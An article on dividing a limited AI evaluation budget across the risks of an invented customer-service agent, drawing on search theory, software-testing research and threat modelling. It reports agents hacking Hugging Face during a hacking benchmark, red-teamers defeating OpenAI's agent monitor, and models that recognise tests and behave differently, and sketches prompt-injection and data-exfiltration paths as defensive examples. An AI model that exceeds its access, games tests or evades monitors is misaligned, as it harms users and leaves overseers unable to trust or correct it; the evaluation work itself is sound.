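# Allocating a limited evaluation budget across the risks of an AI deployment

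## What an evaluation budget buys and why it runs out

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers, their customers and independent testers run evaluations before a system goes into use, and often again afterwards. A system that reads text, calls other software and acts on the results can fail in more ways than anyone can check, so evaluators have to choose which risks to test and how thoroughly to test each one. Their evaluation budget consists of money, computing power ("compute"), experts' working time and calendar time, any of which can run out before the others.

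An evaluation tests a deployment, which is an AI model in use together with its instructions, tools, permissions, users and setting. A language model that can only write text may give a customer a wrong answer, but the same model with write access to a database can erase the customer's account. Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, for many risks, the rules and safeguards around a model matter no less than the model itself. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The funder Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that researchers do not yet understand how additions such as tools and new prompts change a model's performance. Results for the bare model are therefore a poor substitute for tests of the whole deployment. Most people also encounter AI through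 banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy systems they did not build, as Miriam Vogel, head of the organisation EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

A test episode is one run of the system on one test case, which the evaluator scores as a failure or not. The failure rate is the share of episodes of a stated kind in which the system fails. The kind matters because a system may fail on a large share of the emails that a tester wrote to trick it and on almost none of the emails that customers send. The failure rate in real use is called prevalence.

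### An invented deployment

Take an invented company whose customer-service agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and can change a database. Before launch, the company's evaluators list four risks:

- (A) refunds that the agent issues because of instructions hidden in an email
- (B) leaks of another customer's data
- (C) false statements about customers' rights
- (D) destructive changes to the database

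A fifth risk, (E), which nobody listed, is that the agent fails on emails in languages other than English. The hypothetical budget is 1,000 episodes.

Dividing the 1,000 episodes equally would give each listed risk 250 and E none. Suppose a failure happens on average once in 1,000 episodes of its kind, with each episode independent of the others. It would have about a 22% chance of appearing at least once in 250 episodes (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). Even if the company used all 1,000 episodes to test for that one failure, the chance would rise only to about 63%. In an agent that handles thousands of emails a week, a failure that rare would still happen every few days.

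### The ladder of test types

Episodes also differ greatly in the resources they require. Wei's *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the research organisation RAND, arranges the types of evaluation as a ladder, in which more realistic tests require more money, time and expertise.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the cheapest evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For the hypothetical agent, the questions might cover refund deadlines, with four possible answers each, and a short program could score them at almost no cost. Open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer, are the next step up in cost. The agent would draft a reply to a customer, and a person or another model would have to judge whether the reply is true.

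Long-form tasks rank above these, an approach that Wei credits to the UK government's AI Security Institute. The evaluator sets a complex goal and observes whether the model can complete the many steps towards it with little or no help. The company would need a working copy of its order system and a test database that the agent can damage. Human uplift studies are at the top. They are usually randomised trials, and they measure how much access to a model improves a person's ability to do something. RAND has used this method to study whether models would help a malicious actor make a biological weapon. A shop has no obvious use for such a trial. The nearest equivalent would be expert red teaming, in which the company pays fraud specialists to try to make a copy of the agent fail.

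The four listed risks need different levels of testing. False statements about rights (C) can show up in a written reply, so open-ended questions can test for much of that risk. Only a test with real tools would reveal a destructive database change (D), because a model that answers correctly when asked whether it should delete records may still delete them at the tenth step of a muddled task. Tests for hidden instructions (A) and data leaks (B) likewise need at least a simulated refund tool and another customer's data that could leak. Tests that only ask questions would thus cover C fairly well and the rest badly, so comparing the number of tests per risk could mislead.

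### Prices in 2026

Public cost figures exist mainly for the most expensive evaluations, and they come from work on the most advanced models. In July and August 2026, two staff members of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses such models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in API credits, which are prepaid units for using a developer's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment.

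Much of that work was reading. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Three people could not read all this in the time they had, so they handed much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Dividing the credits by the number of transcripts gives about $300 per transcript. This figure is crude, because the credits also paid for experiments and for sorting the messages, but it suggests that scoring a long agent run can itself be a serious expense. A cheaper way of scoring adds its own errors to the result. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned their reliance on AI could weaken the findings.

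A single very large run can cost more than the whole investigation. *OpenAI Says a Cyber Pipeline Racks Up $1.2 Million in API Costs* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced one run of an automated system that hunts for security flaws at $1,213,430. The agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and found 2,308 potential vulnerabilities, of which OpenAI counted 948 as serious. They were testing ordinary software, not an AI system, so the figure shows only what running many agents for a long time can cost. The price of about $1,280 per serious flaw may well be a bargain for a target as important as Linux, but not for a shop.

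Other projects show how much staff time evaluations take. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six evaluators are to work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, examining training, evaluations and internal use of the models.

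Some of what evaluators pay for is wasted. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and METR found that some of its tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the target software through the specified flaw. The benchmark's developers had not intended this, and impossible tasks are not always easy to spot in advance. When an agent works on one for hours, evaluators pay for a full episode and get no measurement of its hacking skill. Long tasks have more parts that can break than multiple-choice questions do, so part of any budget for them should go to checking the tests.

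### What runs out first

Compute probably cost more than staff time in METR's investigation. Even if all three investigators had earned $503,000 a year, the top salary METR offers, and worked every weekday from their arrival at OpenAI on 29 July to publication on 26 August, their pay would have been about $120,000, less than a third of the value of the API credits. Yet Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in summer 2026 that AI safety research is limited mainly by a shortage of people, not money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with Business Insider. METR then had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted many times that number.

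The funding record supports Barnes's point. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Yet Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a statement in METR's voice that describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced", and behind on building benchmarks and on the assessments that companies and governments request. Both can be true if money arrives faster than people who can use it, a constraint that an evaluator who plans only in dollars will miss.

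Calendar time and access are often outside the evaluator's control. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that developers now give them days with a new model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. Outside researchers also often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these limits arise because the arrangement is voluntary and testers depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI gave METR's investigators unusually high usage limits and invited them back twice after an initial two-day visit. Without the higher limits and extra visits, the investigators would have struggled to spend $400,000 in credits.

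Benchmarks also become less useful once most models score near the maximum, because they no longer separate better models from worse ones. If everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark, said Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, which built its own test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same concern about tests of whether models behave as their developers intend, since it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

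Replacing a worn-out benchmark can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To do so responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid. Twenty tasks would thus cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted one. One AI company told Canal that its model could instead find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

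The invented company would have the same problem on a small scale. If it fixes the agent after each round of testing and then reuses the same 1,000 emails, its scores will increasingly reflect how well the team has dealt with those particular emails. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Chan noted, and may then behave differently than they would with customers. A realistic test environment makes the test harder for a model to recognise, but it costs more.

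### Three choices

An evaluator with a fixed budget makes three choices: which risks to test, how many episodes each risk gets, and how much to spend on each episode. Suppose that testing risk *i* costs a set-up sum *Fᵢ* before the first episode, and that each of its *nᵢ* episodes then costs *cᵢ*. With a budget *B*, the plan must satisfy

Σ (*Fᵢ* + *nᵢcᵢ*) ≤ *B*

where the sum runs over the risks that the evaluator tests. The first choice settles which risks appear in the sum, and the other two settle *nᵢ* and *cᵢ*. Set-up costs make a new risk more expensive than another episode on an old one, since somebody has to build the test database or write the emails in Spanish. That gives evaluators a standing reason to keep testing what they already test.

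More of one quantity does not always make up for too little of another. If every episode stops after the agent's first reply, no number of episodes will reveal a database change that comes at the tenth step. One long, realistic run gives almost no information about how often the agent fails. The hypothetical budget of 1,000 episodes ignores set-up costs and assumes all episodes cost the same, which makes the first two choices easier to study. If the company made each episode twice as expensive, the same budget would cover only 500.

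Most evaluators make these choices by targeting, which means testing where they have reason to think failures are likely or would be costly. They can identify these places in four ways. In threat modelling, they write down who or what could cause which harm, and by what path, and then place tests along that path. In static analysis, they examine the system's code, settings and permissions without running it. They can also use incident data, meaning records of harm or near-harm from systems in use or under test, to see where similar systems have already failed. In adaptive testing, they use earlier results to choose what to test next.

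Each guide can also direct tests away from something important. Risk E may become a blind spot, a kind of failure that the chosen tests have little or no chance of revealing. A blind spot matters most when the company has to justify the launch with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If all 1,000 invented episodes used English emails and the agent passed every one, the company would still have no direct evidence of how the agent handles a customer who writes in Polish.

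## Calculating where the next test is worth most

The value of a test lies in the harm that it helps to avert. Suppose a system has a certain flaw with probability *q*, the flaw shows in a share *p* of the tests aimed at it, and missing it would cost *H*. One test misses an existing flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the company repairs every flaw it finds, *n* tests avert an expected harm of

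*qH*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Subtracting the value of *n* tests from that of *n* + 1 gives the value of the next one:

*qHp*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test's value per dollar is the harm it is expected to avert divided by its cost. This value falls with every test on the same risk, because a further test helps only if all the earlier ones missed the flaw. An evaluator should keep buying whichever test has the highest value per dollar. When the money runs out, the value per dollar of the next test will be roughly equal across all the tested risks, since otherwise moving money from a risk where it is lower to one where it is higher would avert more harm.

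David Blackwell had worked out this rule for a search problem by 1964. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the problem, in which a searcher looks for an object in one of several boxes and may overlook it even in the right box. The quickest search always opens the box with the highest ratio of the chance of finding the object on this look to the time the look takes. This is because the expected search time is lowest when looks come in descending order of this ratio, and that order is always feasible because each further look in the same box has a lower ratio than the last. The box problem has only one object, but an agent can have several flaws at once, some far more harmful than others, so the evaluator's version of the rule includes *H*.

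### The best split of 1,000 tests

The invented company makes the following guesses for its four listed risks, with *H* in thousands of dollars. All tests cost the same.

| Risk | *q* | *p* | *H* | Value of first test | Tests in best plan | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refunds from hidden instructions | 0.5 | 0.02 | 200 | 2.0 | 99 | 86.5 |
| B: leaks of another customer's data | 0.2 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 262 | 146.2 |
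| C: false statements about rights | 0.9 | 0.10 | 20 | 1.8 | 18 | 15.3 |
| D: destructive database changes | 0.05 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 621 | 231.4 |

If the company tested nothing, its expected loss would be the sum of *qH* over the four risks, or $818,000. The best plan would reduce that by about $479,000. After that, one more test on any of the four risks would be worth about $270.

D gets most of the tests even though its first test is worth the least. Under the rule, the first tests go to A, and C starts getting tests after about five. Each test on C lowers the value of the next by a tenth, so C soon needs no more. D gets no tests until the company has run about 220 on the other three risks. After that, most of the budget goes to D, because each test on it lowers the value of the next by only a thousandth. A company that can run only 200 tests should therefore leave D out, although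 D accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Because the best proportions depend on the budget, the company should not rank the risks once and fund them in the same proportions at every budget.

Other plans do much worse. An equal split of 250 tests per risk averts about $371,000. Giving C 910 tests and the others 30 each averts about $106,000, because testing can save at most $18,000 on C.

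These figures assume that the tests are independent. If 100 of the emails for A are near copies of one trick, they are worth far fewer than 100 tests. The formula also assumes, as the first search theorists did, that returns diminish exponentially. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered this fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other problems, and extended the theory to other patterns of diminishing returns.

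### When the guesses are wrong

Suppose the true probability of D's flaw is still 0.05 but the company guesses 0.005. The rule then assigns D only 148 tests and moves most of the rest to B. The plan's true value is about $376,000, barely more than that of the equal split, which needed no guesses, even though the plan looks excellent under the company's estimate. Guessing too high does even more damage in this example. With a guess of 0.5, the rule assigns D 996 of the 1,000 tests.

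| Plan | A | B | C | D | Harm truly averted ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 99 | 262 | 18 | 621 | 479 |
| *q* for D guessed as 0.005 | 190 | 627 | 35 | 148 | 376 |
| Equal split | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 371 |
| *q* for D guessed as 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 996 | 323 |
| Mostly C | 30 | 30 | 910 | 30 | 106 |

The company's guess could quite plausibly be off by a factor of ten for a rare flaw that nobody has seen, and testing would seldom expose the error. Even with 621 tests on D, the company would most likely see no failure whether its guess was right or wrong.

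Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proves a general version of this weakness in search theory, which began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War and is still used by the US Coast Guard to plan rescues. The theory's optimal plan maximises the chance of detection according to the searcher's own beliefs. Hong shows that, under mild conditions, for any set of beliefs there is another that would have given a higher true chance of detection at every moment.

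In one of Hong's examples, an object is in one of two locations, and a unit of effort spent in the right one finds it 63% of the time. With four units, a searcher who thinks both locations equally likely splits the effort and succeeds 86% of the time. A searcher who is 90% sure of one location puts more effort there, and succeeds 95% of the time if the object is there but only 59% of the time if it is in the other. An evaluator who doubts such a confident guess therefore has good reason to move part of the way back towards an equal split.

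Risk E, failure on emails in other languages, has no row in the first table. Leaving a risk off the list has the same effect as setting its *q* to zero, so the rule allocates nothing to it, however large the budget. This is one reason to keep a random reserve, part of the budget set aside for cases drawn at random from real or expected use.

### Where the three numbers come from

Nobody can look up *q*, but some signs suggest that it is high. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) lists several reasons to suspect a piece of software: the least experienced programmer wrote it, it has failed before, it needed heavy changes after an inspection, it was part of a late redesign, or a designer feels uneasy about it. Most of these carry over to an AI agent. A refund tool that the company rewrote a week before launch should get a higher *q* than an order lookup that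 has worked for years. I think most testers would agree that such signs rank risks fairly well, but the signs are not enough to determine whether *q* is 0.05 or 0.005.

A small trial run can help estimate *p*. The company could also plant a flaw in a copy of the agent and count how often its tests catch it, although planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones. For cases where no test has failed yet, Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, adapts a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The tester sorts test runs by kind of behaviour, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divides by the number of tests. If six kinds occurred exactly once in 200 tests, the next test has about a 3% chance of showing a new kind. A first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next test fails is estimated to be at most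 3%. This limit applies to the product of *q* and *p*, and only to failures that the scoring would recognise.

The evaluator can also raise *p* by writing better tests. If better tests doubled D's *p* to 0.002, the same 621 tests would avert about $356,000 of harm from D instead of $231,000. That gain exceeds the difference between the equal split and the best one. Time spent improving the hardest tests may therefore avert more harm than time spent refining the split.

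*H* combines the harm of one failure with the number of failures expected before someone notices. That number depends on prevalence, which can differ widely from *p*. If a repair would remove only half of the harm, the evaluator should halve *H* and also subtract the cost of the repair.

### Tests that share costs

An email with a hidden instruction telling the agent to forward another customer's order history tests both risk A and risk B, so its value is the sum of what it adds for each. Evaluators who fill a separate quota for each risk will tend to overlook such tests.

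The value of the next test does not show whether testing D justifies the set-up cost of a test database, so the company has to compare whole plans. If it left D out and spent all 1,000 tests on the other three risks, it would avert about $312,000. If it included D, it could spend the equivalent of about 500 tests on the database and still avert as much. The case for building the database is stronger if the tests for A and B also run on it.

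### Findings that would change no decision

The detection formula assumes that the company acts on what it finds. Decision theorists use a broader measure, the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing a result beforehand. A result that would not change the decision has no value by this measure, even if it is alarming.

Suppose the company could simply take away the agent's right to change the database, which would remove risk D but create extra work for staff. Without tests, D carries an expected loss of $500,000. After 621 tests without a failure, the probability of the flaw falls from 5% to about 2.7% and the expected loss to about $275,000. The value of those tests depends on the cost of the extra work:

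- At $250,000, the company should take the right away whatever the tests show, so the tests are worth nothing.
- At $400,000, it should take the right away if it cannot test, but leave it in place after 621 clean results. The tests are worth about $122,000.
- At $600,000, it should act only if a test fails, and the tests are worth about $218,000.

In the $400,000 case, the value comes from the clean results, which the detection formula values at zero. An evaluator should therefore find out what the company would do after each possible result before running 621 tests on D.

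Organisations may also ignore results that should change their decisions. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) includes this among the barriers to effective testing, describing developers under a tight deadline who dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal. If managers are only 50% likely to act on a finding, the test is worth half as much as it would be if they were certain to act.

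### When targeted tests beat random ones

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether choosing tests cleverly is worth the effort. Much of the argument concerned partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and tests at least one input from each, rather than picking inputs at random without regard to group.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing in simulations, using 25 or 50 groups with one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9%. Partition testing had only a small advantage, even though these failure rates should have suited it, because one test reveals most of what there is to know about a group that nearly always fails. According to Hamlet and Taylor, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. Random testing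 is therefore the better choice if its tests are much cheaper to produce.

Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the result came from the simulation's settings, so they varied them. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should, and a group's failure rate was unrelated to how often random tests would reach it. Across many variations of the original model, random testing stayed at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing had a larger advantage when random tests seldom reached the failure-prone groups. They concluded that the advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures can occur, and that dividing up the inputs does little by itself.

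Weyuker and Jeng (1991) examined the question mathematically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. A small example shows the effect they found. If 10 of 100 possible inputs cause failures, two random tests find a failure 19% of the time. Splitting the inputs into halves and testing each once gives 20% if all the failures are in one half, and 19% if they are evenly spread. If the inputs are instead split into groups of 10 and 90, again with one test each, the tester is certain to find a failure when the small group contains them all. When the large group contains them all, the chance drops to 11%, compared with 19% for random testing.

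Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing when the groups are of equal size and get equal numbers of tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports more generally that partition testing is never worse, wherever the failures lie, if and only if each group gets tests in proportion to its size. Here, a method's performance is its chance of finding at least one failure. The proof requires groups that do not overlap, the same total number of tests for both methods, and random selection within each group. *PSALM* (2025) still cites this guarantee as the main reason for proportional sampling's influence.

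Proportional sampling is guaranteed to do no worse than random testing, but it may not do much better. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a refined version beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and accept that other splits may be better for testers who know something. The invented company is between these two cases, since it has guesses but little evidence for them.

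### Finding faults and improving reliability

Most of these studies judged testing methods by how likely they were to find a failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead measured how often the software would still fail in use after its developers had repaired everything the tests found. The paper compared debug testing, which looks for failures where the tester expects them, with operational testing, which draws test cases as frequently as they occur in real use.

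In the simplest case, the system has a single flaw, which a debug test reveals with probability *d* and an operational test with probability *f*. If the budget covers either *T*₁ debug tests or *T*₂ operational tests, and both probabilities are small, debug testing is more likely to find the flaw when *dT*₁ > *fT*₂. For example, if a debug test is ten times as likely to reveal the flaw but costs twenty times as much, operational testing is the better use of the budget.

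When a program has several flaws, the testing method that finds more failures can leave the software worse. In one example, a program has one large flaw that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones that each cause failures in 0.1%. The goal is to cut the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% with six tests. Debug testing uses one test on each flaw, with a 50% chance of revealing each small flaw and a 1% chance of revealing the large one. It finds at least one flaw 97% of the time but reaches the target only 4% of the time. Operational testing finds a flaw only 9% of the time but reaches the target 6% of the time, because each of its six tests could reveal the large flaw. If debug testing were certain to reveal every small flaw, it would always reach the target.

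Which method is better can also depend on the number of tests. In another of their examples, debug testing leaves the more reliable program after 400 tests, the two methods are equal after about 1,318, and operational testing is clearly better after 10,000.

Frankl and colleagues call the worst case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing flaws that hardly matter. The invented company would be in this position if it gave C 910 tests. That plan would avert less than a quarter as much harm as the best plan, but it would look better by two measures. If the four flaws are independent, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with 89% for the best plan. It would also produce about 82 failures for the evaluators to report, compared with about three.

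The analysis assumes that testers notice every failure, that each repair works completely and causes no new failures, and that flaws do not overlap. Repairs to an AI agent often break these assumptions, since a new instruction that stops one bad behaviour can cause another. The analysis also measures a flaw's importance only by how often it causes failures, not by how much harm each failure does. For risks such as D, where a single failure could be ruinous, operational testing would therefore look better in this analysis than it should.

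### Test sensitivity and dangerous capabilities

Bova and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tests for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI models. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. Tests never raise false alarms. The sensitivity of testing at a given level, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which tests detect that a model has reached level *y*. If a model's true level is *Y* and the evaluators want to know whether it has passed a threshold *y*\*, the probability that they miss the crossing is

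exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *Y*

This has the same form as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with accumulated sensitivity in place of the number of tests. Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level help detect the crossing.

In these illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If sensitivity is low but even across the scale, evaluators miss the crossing of the threshold slightly less than 10% of the time. If sensitivity collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, they miss it about 40% of the time. Quadrupling the sensitivity below level 6 reduces this to about 10%, even with the same collapse. If the threshold is instead above the point of collapse, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time in both cases where sensitivity collapses.

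Bova and colleagues simulated a growing test suite and advise evaluators to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of a model's abilities and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who fund only the nearby tests fall further behind as models improve, while those who test only for a distant threshold may not see a model approaching it. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers expect their assumptions to fail in practice. They also found no straightforward way to work out *r*(*y*) from the scores in published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, so evaluators must guess at test sensitivity, much as the invented company guesses at *p*.

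## Threat modelling: working back from possible harms

To decide where the next test is worth most, an evaluator needs a list of risks and three guesses about each. Threat modelling is a common way to draw up the list, and it gives each guess a reason that others can check. The evaluator starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure for AI agents and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In the paper's example, a developer who runs a small booking service lets the agent answer customers' emails, so much of the analysis carries over to the invented company.

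### From a harm to a test

The first step is to list what could be harmed. Van hamme and colleagues draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and mark where the data crosses from one level of trust to another. They then ask how bad it would be if each asset leaked, was wrongly changed or became unavailable. The invented company's assets include its refund account, customers' data and the order database. Microsoft advises teams to add abstract assets such as trust and correctness, which they often under-protect. Without that advice, the company might have left out risk C, false statements about customers' rights.

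The next step is to identify the actors and accidents that could cause each harm. Van hamme and colleagues include only actors who have a motive and a way in, such as a malicious customer or a competitor. They also insist on including accidents. For example, an agent asked to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days might write a database command that omits the word "unpaid" and so cancel paid bookings too. For risk A, refunds from hidden instructions, the obvious actor is a dishonest customer, but an honest one could cause the same harm by pasting another shop's refund instructions into an email.

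The evaluator then traces each path in an attack tree. The tree has the harm at the top, the objectives an attacker must achieve below it, and the routes to each objective below that. In Risk A, the attacker has two objectives: the hidden text must change what the agent does, and the refund must go through. The text could arrive in the body of an email, in an attachment, or in the delivery note, which a customer types at checkout and the agent reads when it looks up the order. The refund could go through because the tool has no limit, or because the agent splits a large sum into several small ones.

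Van hamme and colleagues rate each route as low, moderate or high, according to the skill it requires and the safeguards against it. They give each objective the highest rating among its routes, because an attacker will take the easiest one. They then give the overall risk the lowest rating among its objectives, because the attack must achieve all of them. If the attachment route is rated high but a refund limit keeps the second objective at moderate, risk A is moderate. They accept that this method may underestimate a risk when several moderate routes interact.

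A single safeguard may therefore leave a risk unchanged. In the OpenClaw example, a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records. Cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs left the risk at the top score of 9, because the agent could still send the records by email or hide them in an image link. The score fell to 3 only when the analysts assumed both a list of permitted recipients and a filter on links. An evaluator who retested only the blocked route would wrongly count the first safeguard as a success.

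Finally, each high-ranked path becomes a test with an input, a forbidden action and a scoring rule. For risk A, the input might be an ordinary complaint with an attachment that contains a request for double the price, written in white text on a white page. The agent fails the test if it calls the refund tool for money the company does not owe, even when its written reply is sensible. The best plan gives risk A 99 tests, or 33 different emails for each of the three ways in.

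The number of runs in such designs grows quickly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) tested a research assistant against 22 threats, with 21 attacks per threat and five runs per attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. It split these equally, giving each threat 105 runs regardless of its likelihood or harm. One criterion for choosing the threats was whether they were ready for evaluation. That is understandable, but in the invented company it would count against risk D, destructive database changes, because nobody has built the test database yet.

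### How a matrix can misrank risks

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a score. Van hamme and colleagues use three levels of each, with scores from 1 to 9. Suppose the company rates likelihood as low if *q* is below 10% and high if it is above 60%, and severity as low if *H* is below $100,000 and high if it is above $500,000. It then divides its 1,000 tests in proportion to the scores.

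| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Expected loss, *qH* ($000) | Tests by score | Tests in best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: data leaks | moderate | high | 6 | 200 | 375 | 262 |
| A: refunds from hidden instructions | moderate | moderate | 4 | 100 | 250 | 99 |
| C: false statements about rights | high | low | 3 | 18 | 188 | 18 |
| D: destructive database changes | low | high | 3 | 500 | 187 | 621 |

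D shares last place with C, although its expected loss is about 28 times as large. D also ranks below A, whose expected loss is a fifth of D's. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists both faults, named range compression and risk inversion, among 24 problems with such matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. The split by score would avert about $372,000 of harm, only about $1,000 more than an equal split, while the best split would avert $479,000. Van hamme and colleagues, however, use their matrix to choose safeguards, not to divide up tests.

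Scores also depend on how finely the evaluator describes a risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out that describing risks in more detail produces a longer list, with a lower rating for each risk. If the company listed damage to each database table separately, every entry could look minor. The review still strongly recommends matrices to AI companies, partly because they are easy to use and allow comparisons between very different risks.

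Microsoft would rank risks by impact alone and consider likelihood only when deciding how to respond, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product. In the invented example, this gives the order D, B, A, C, which matches the order by how many tests the best plan gives each. But if *q* for D were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the best plan would give D no tests, while a ranking by impact would still put it first.

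### Turning ratings into *q* and *H*

It is better to replace the ratings with numbers before dividing up the tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives example bands for a five-level matrix, with the lowest likelihood below 1% and the highest above 90%. The bottom band is too wide for rare flaws, since it includes both 0.9% and 0.001%. The evaluator also has to decide what "likelihood" refers to. The chance that the agent has the flaw is *q*, but the number of people who will exploit it and how often they succeed are part of *H*.

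Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separate these quantities. They model the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The invented company could estimate *H* for risk A in the same way. Suppose that, before anyone notices, 100 dishonest customers each send 100 emails, 2% of the emails work, and each success costs $1,000. Multiplying these figures gives the $200,000 in the company's table. The 2% comes from *p* and assumes that real attacks succeed as often as test ones, but the rate would be higher if fraudsters shared a trick that worked.

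### Checklists, system analysis and quantified models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names threat modelling and risk taxonomies (organised lists of risk types) as two prominent ways to identify risks from general-purpose AI. Meta and Anthropic describe using threat modelling, and some developers publish basic risk matrices. The report also finds that evidence on how well any of these practices work in the real world is still limited, so anyone choosing between them has to rely mostly on how they work and what they cost.

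A short checklist takes the least effort. Microsoft suggests three starting points: mapping where untrusted data enters the system, deciding what the system must never do, and planning how to detect and respond to failures at scale. The invented company could go through these in an afternoon and would probably find risks A and D. But a checklist covers items one at a time, and Microsoft warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

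System safety analysts look for those gaps by studying how the parts of the system, the people around it and its setting depend on one another. In the invented company, the agent's designers might assume that the database rejects dangerous commands, while the database's managers assume that the agent asks before making large changes. The records would then disappear even though each part worked as intended. This kind of analysis shows the need for long tests across several tools, which a list of bad inputs would not reveal.

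Quantified models require the most resources. Murray and colleagues built nine, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to break attacks into steps. They multiply the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one, and run many random simulations to carry the uncertainty through to the total. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but such a model can still show an evaluator which guess contributes most to the uncertainty, and so which test would be most informative.

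More detail does not always make a model more accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such sparse data. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45, yet most current models assume no correlations. In the formula for risk A, for example, a popular guide to tricking shop agents would raise both the number of attackers and their success rate. Jackson and colleagues also note that models with different estimates of total damage may still rank the same safeguard as best. Rough numbers may therefore be good enough for dividing up tests.

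### How far experts disagree

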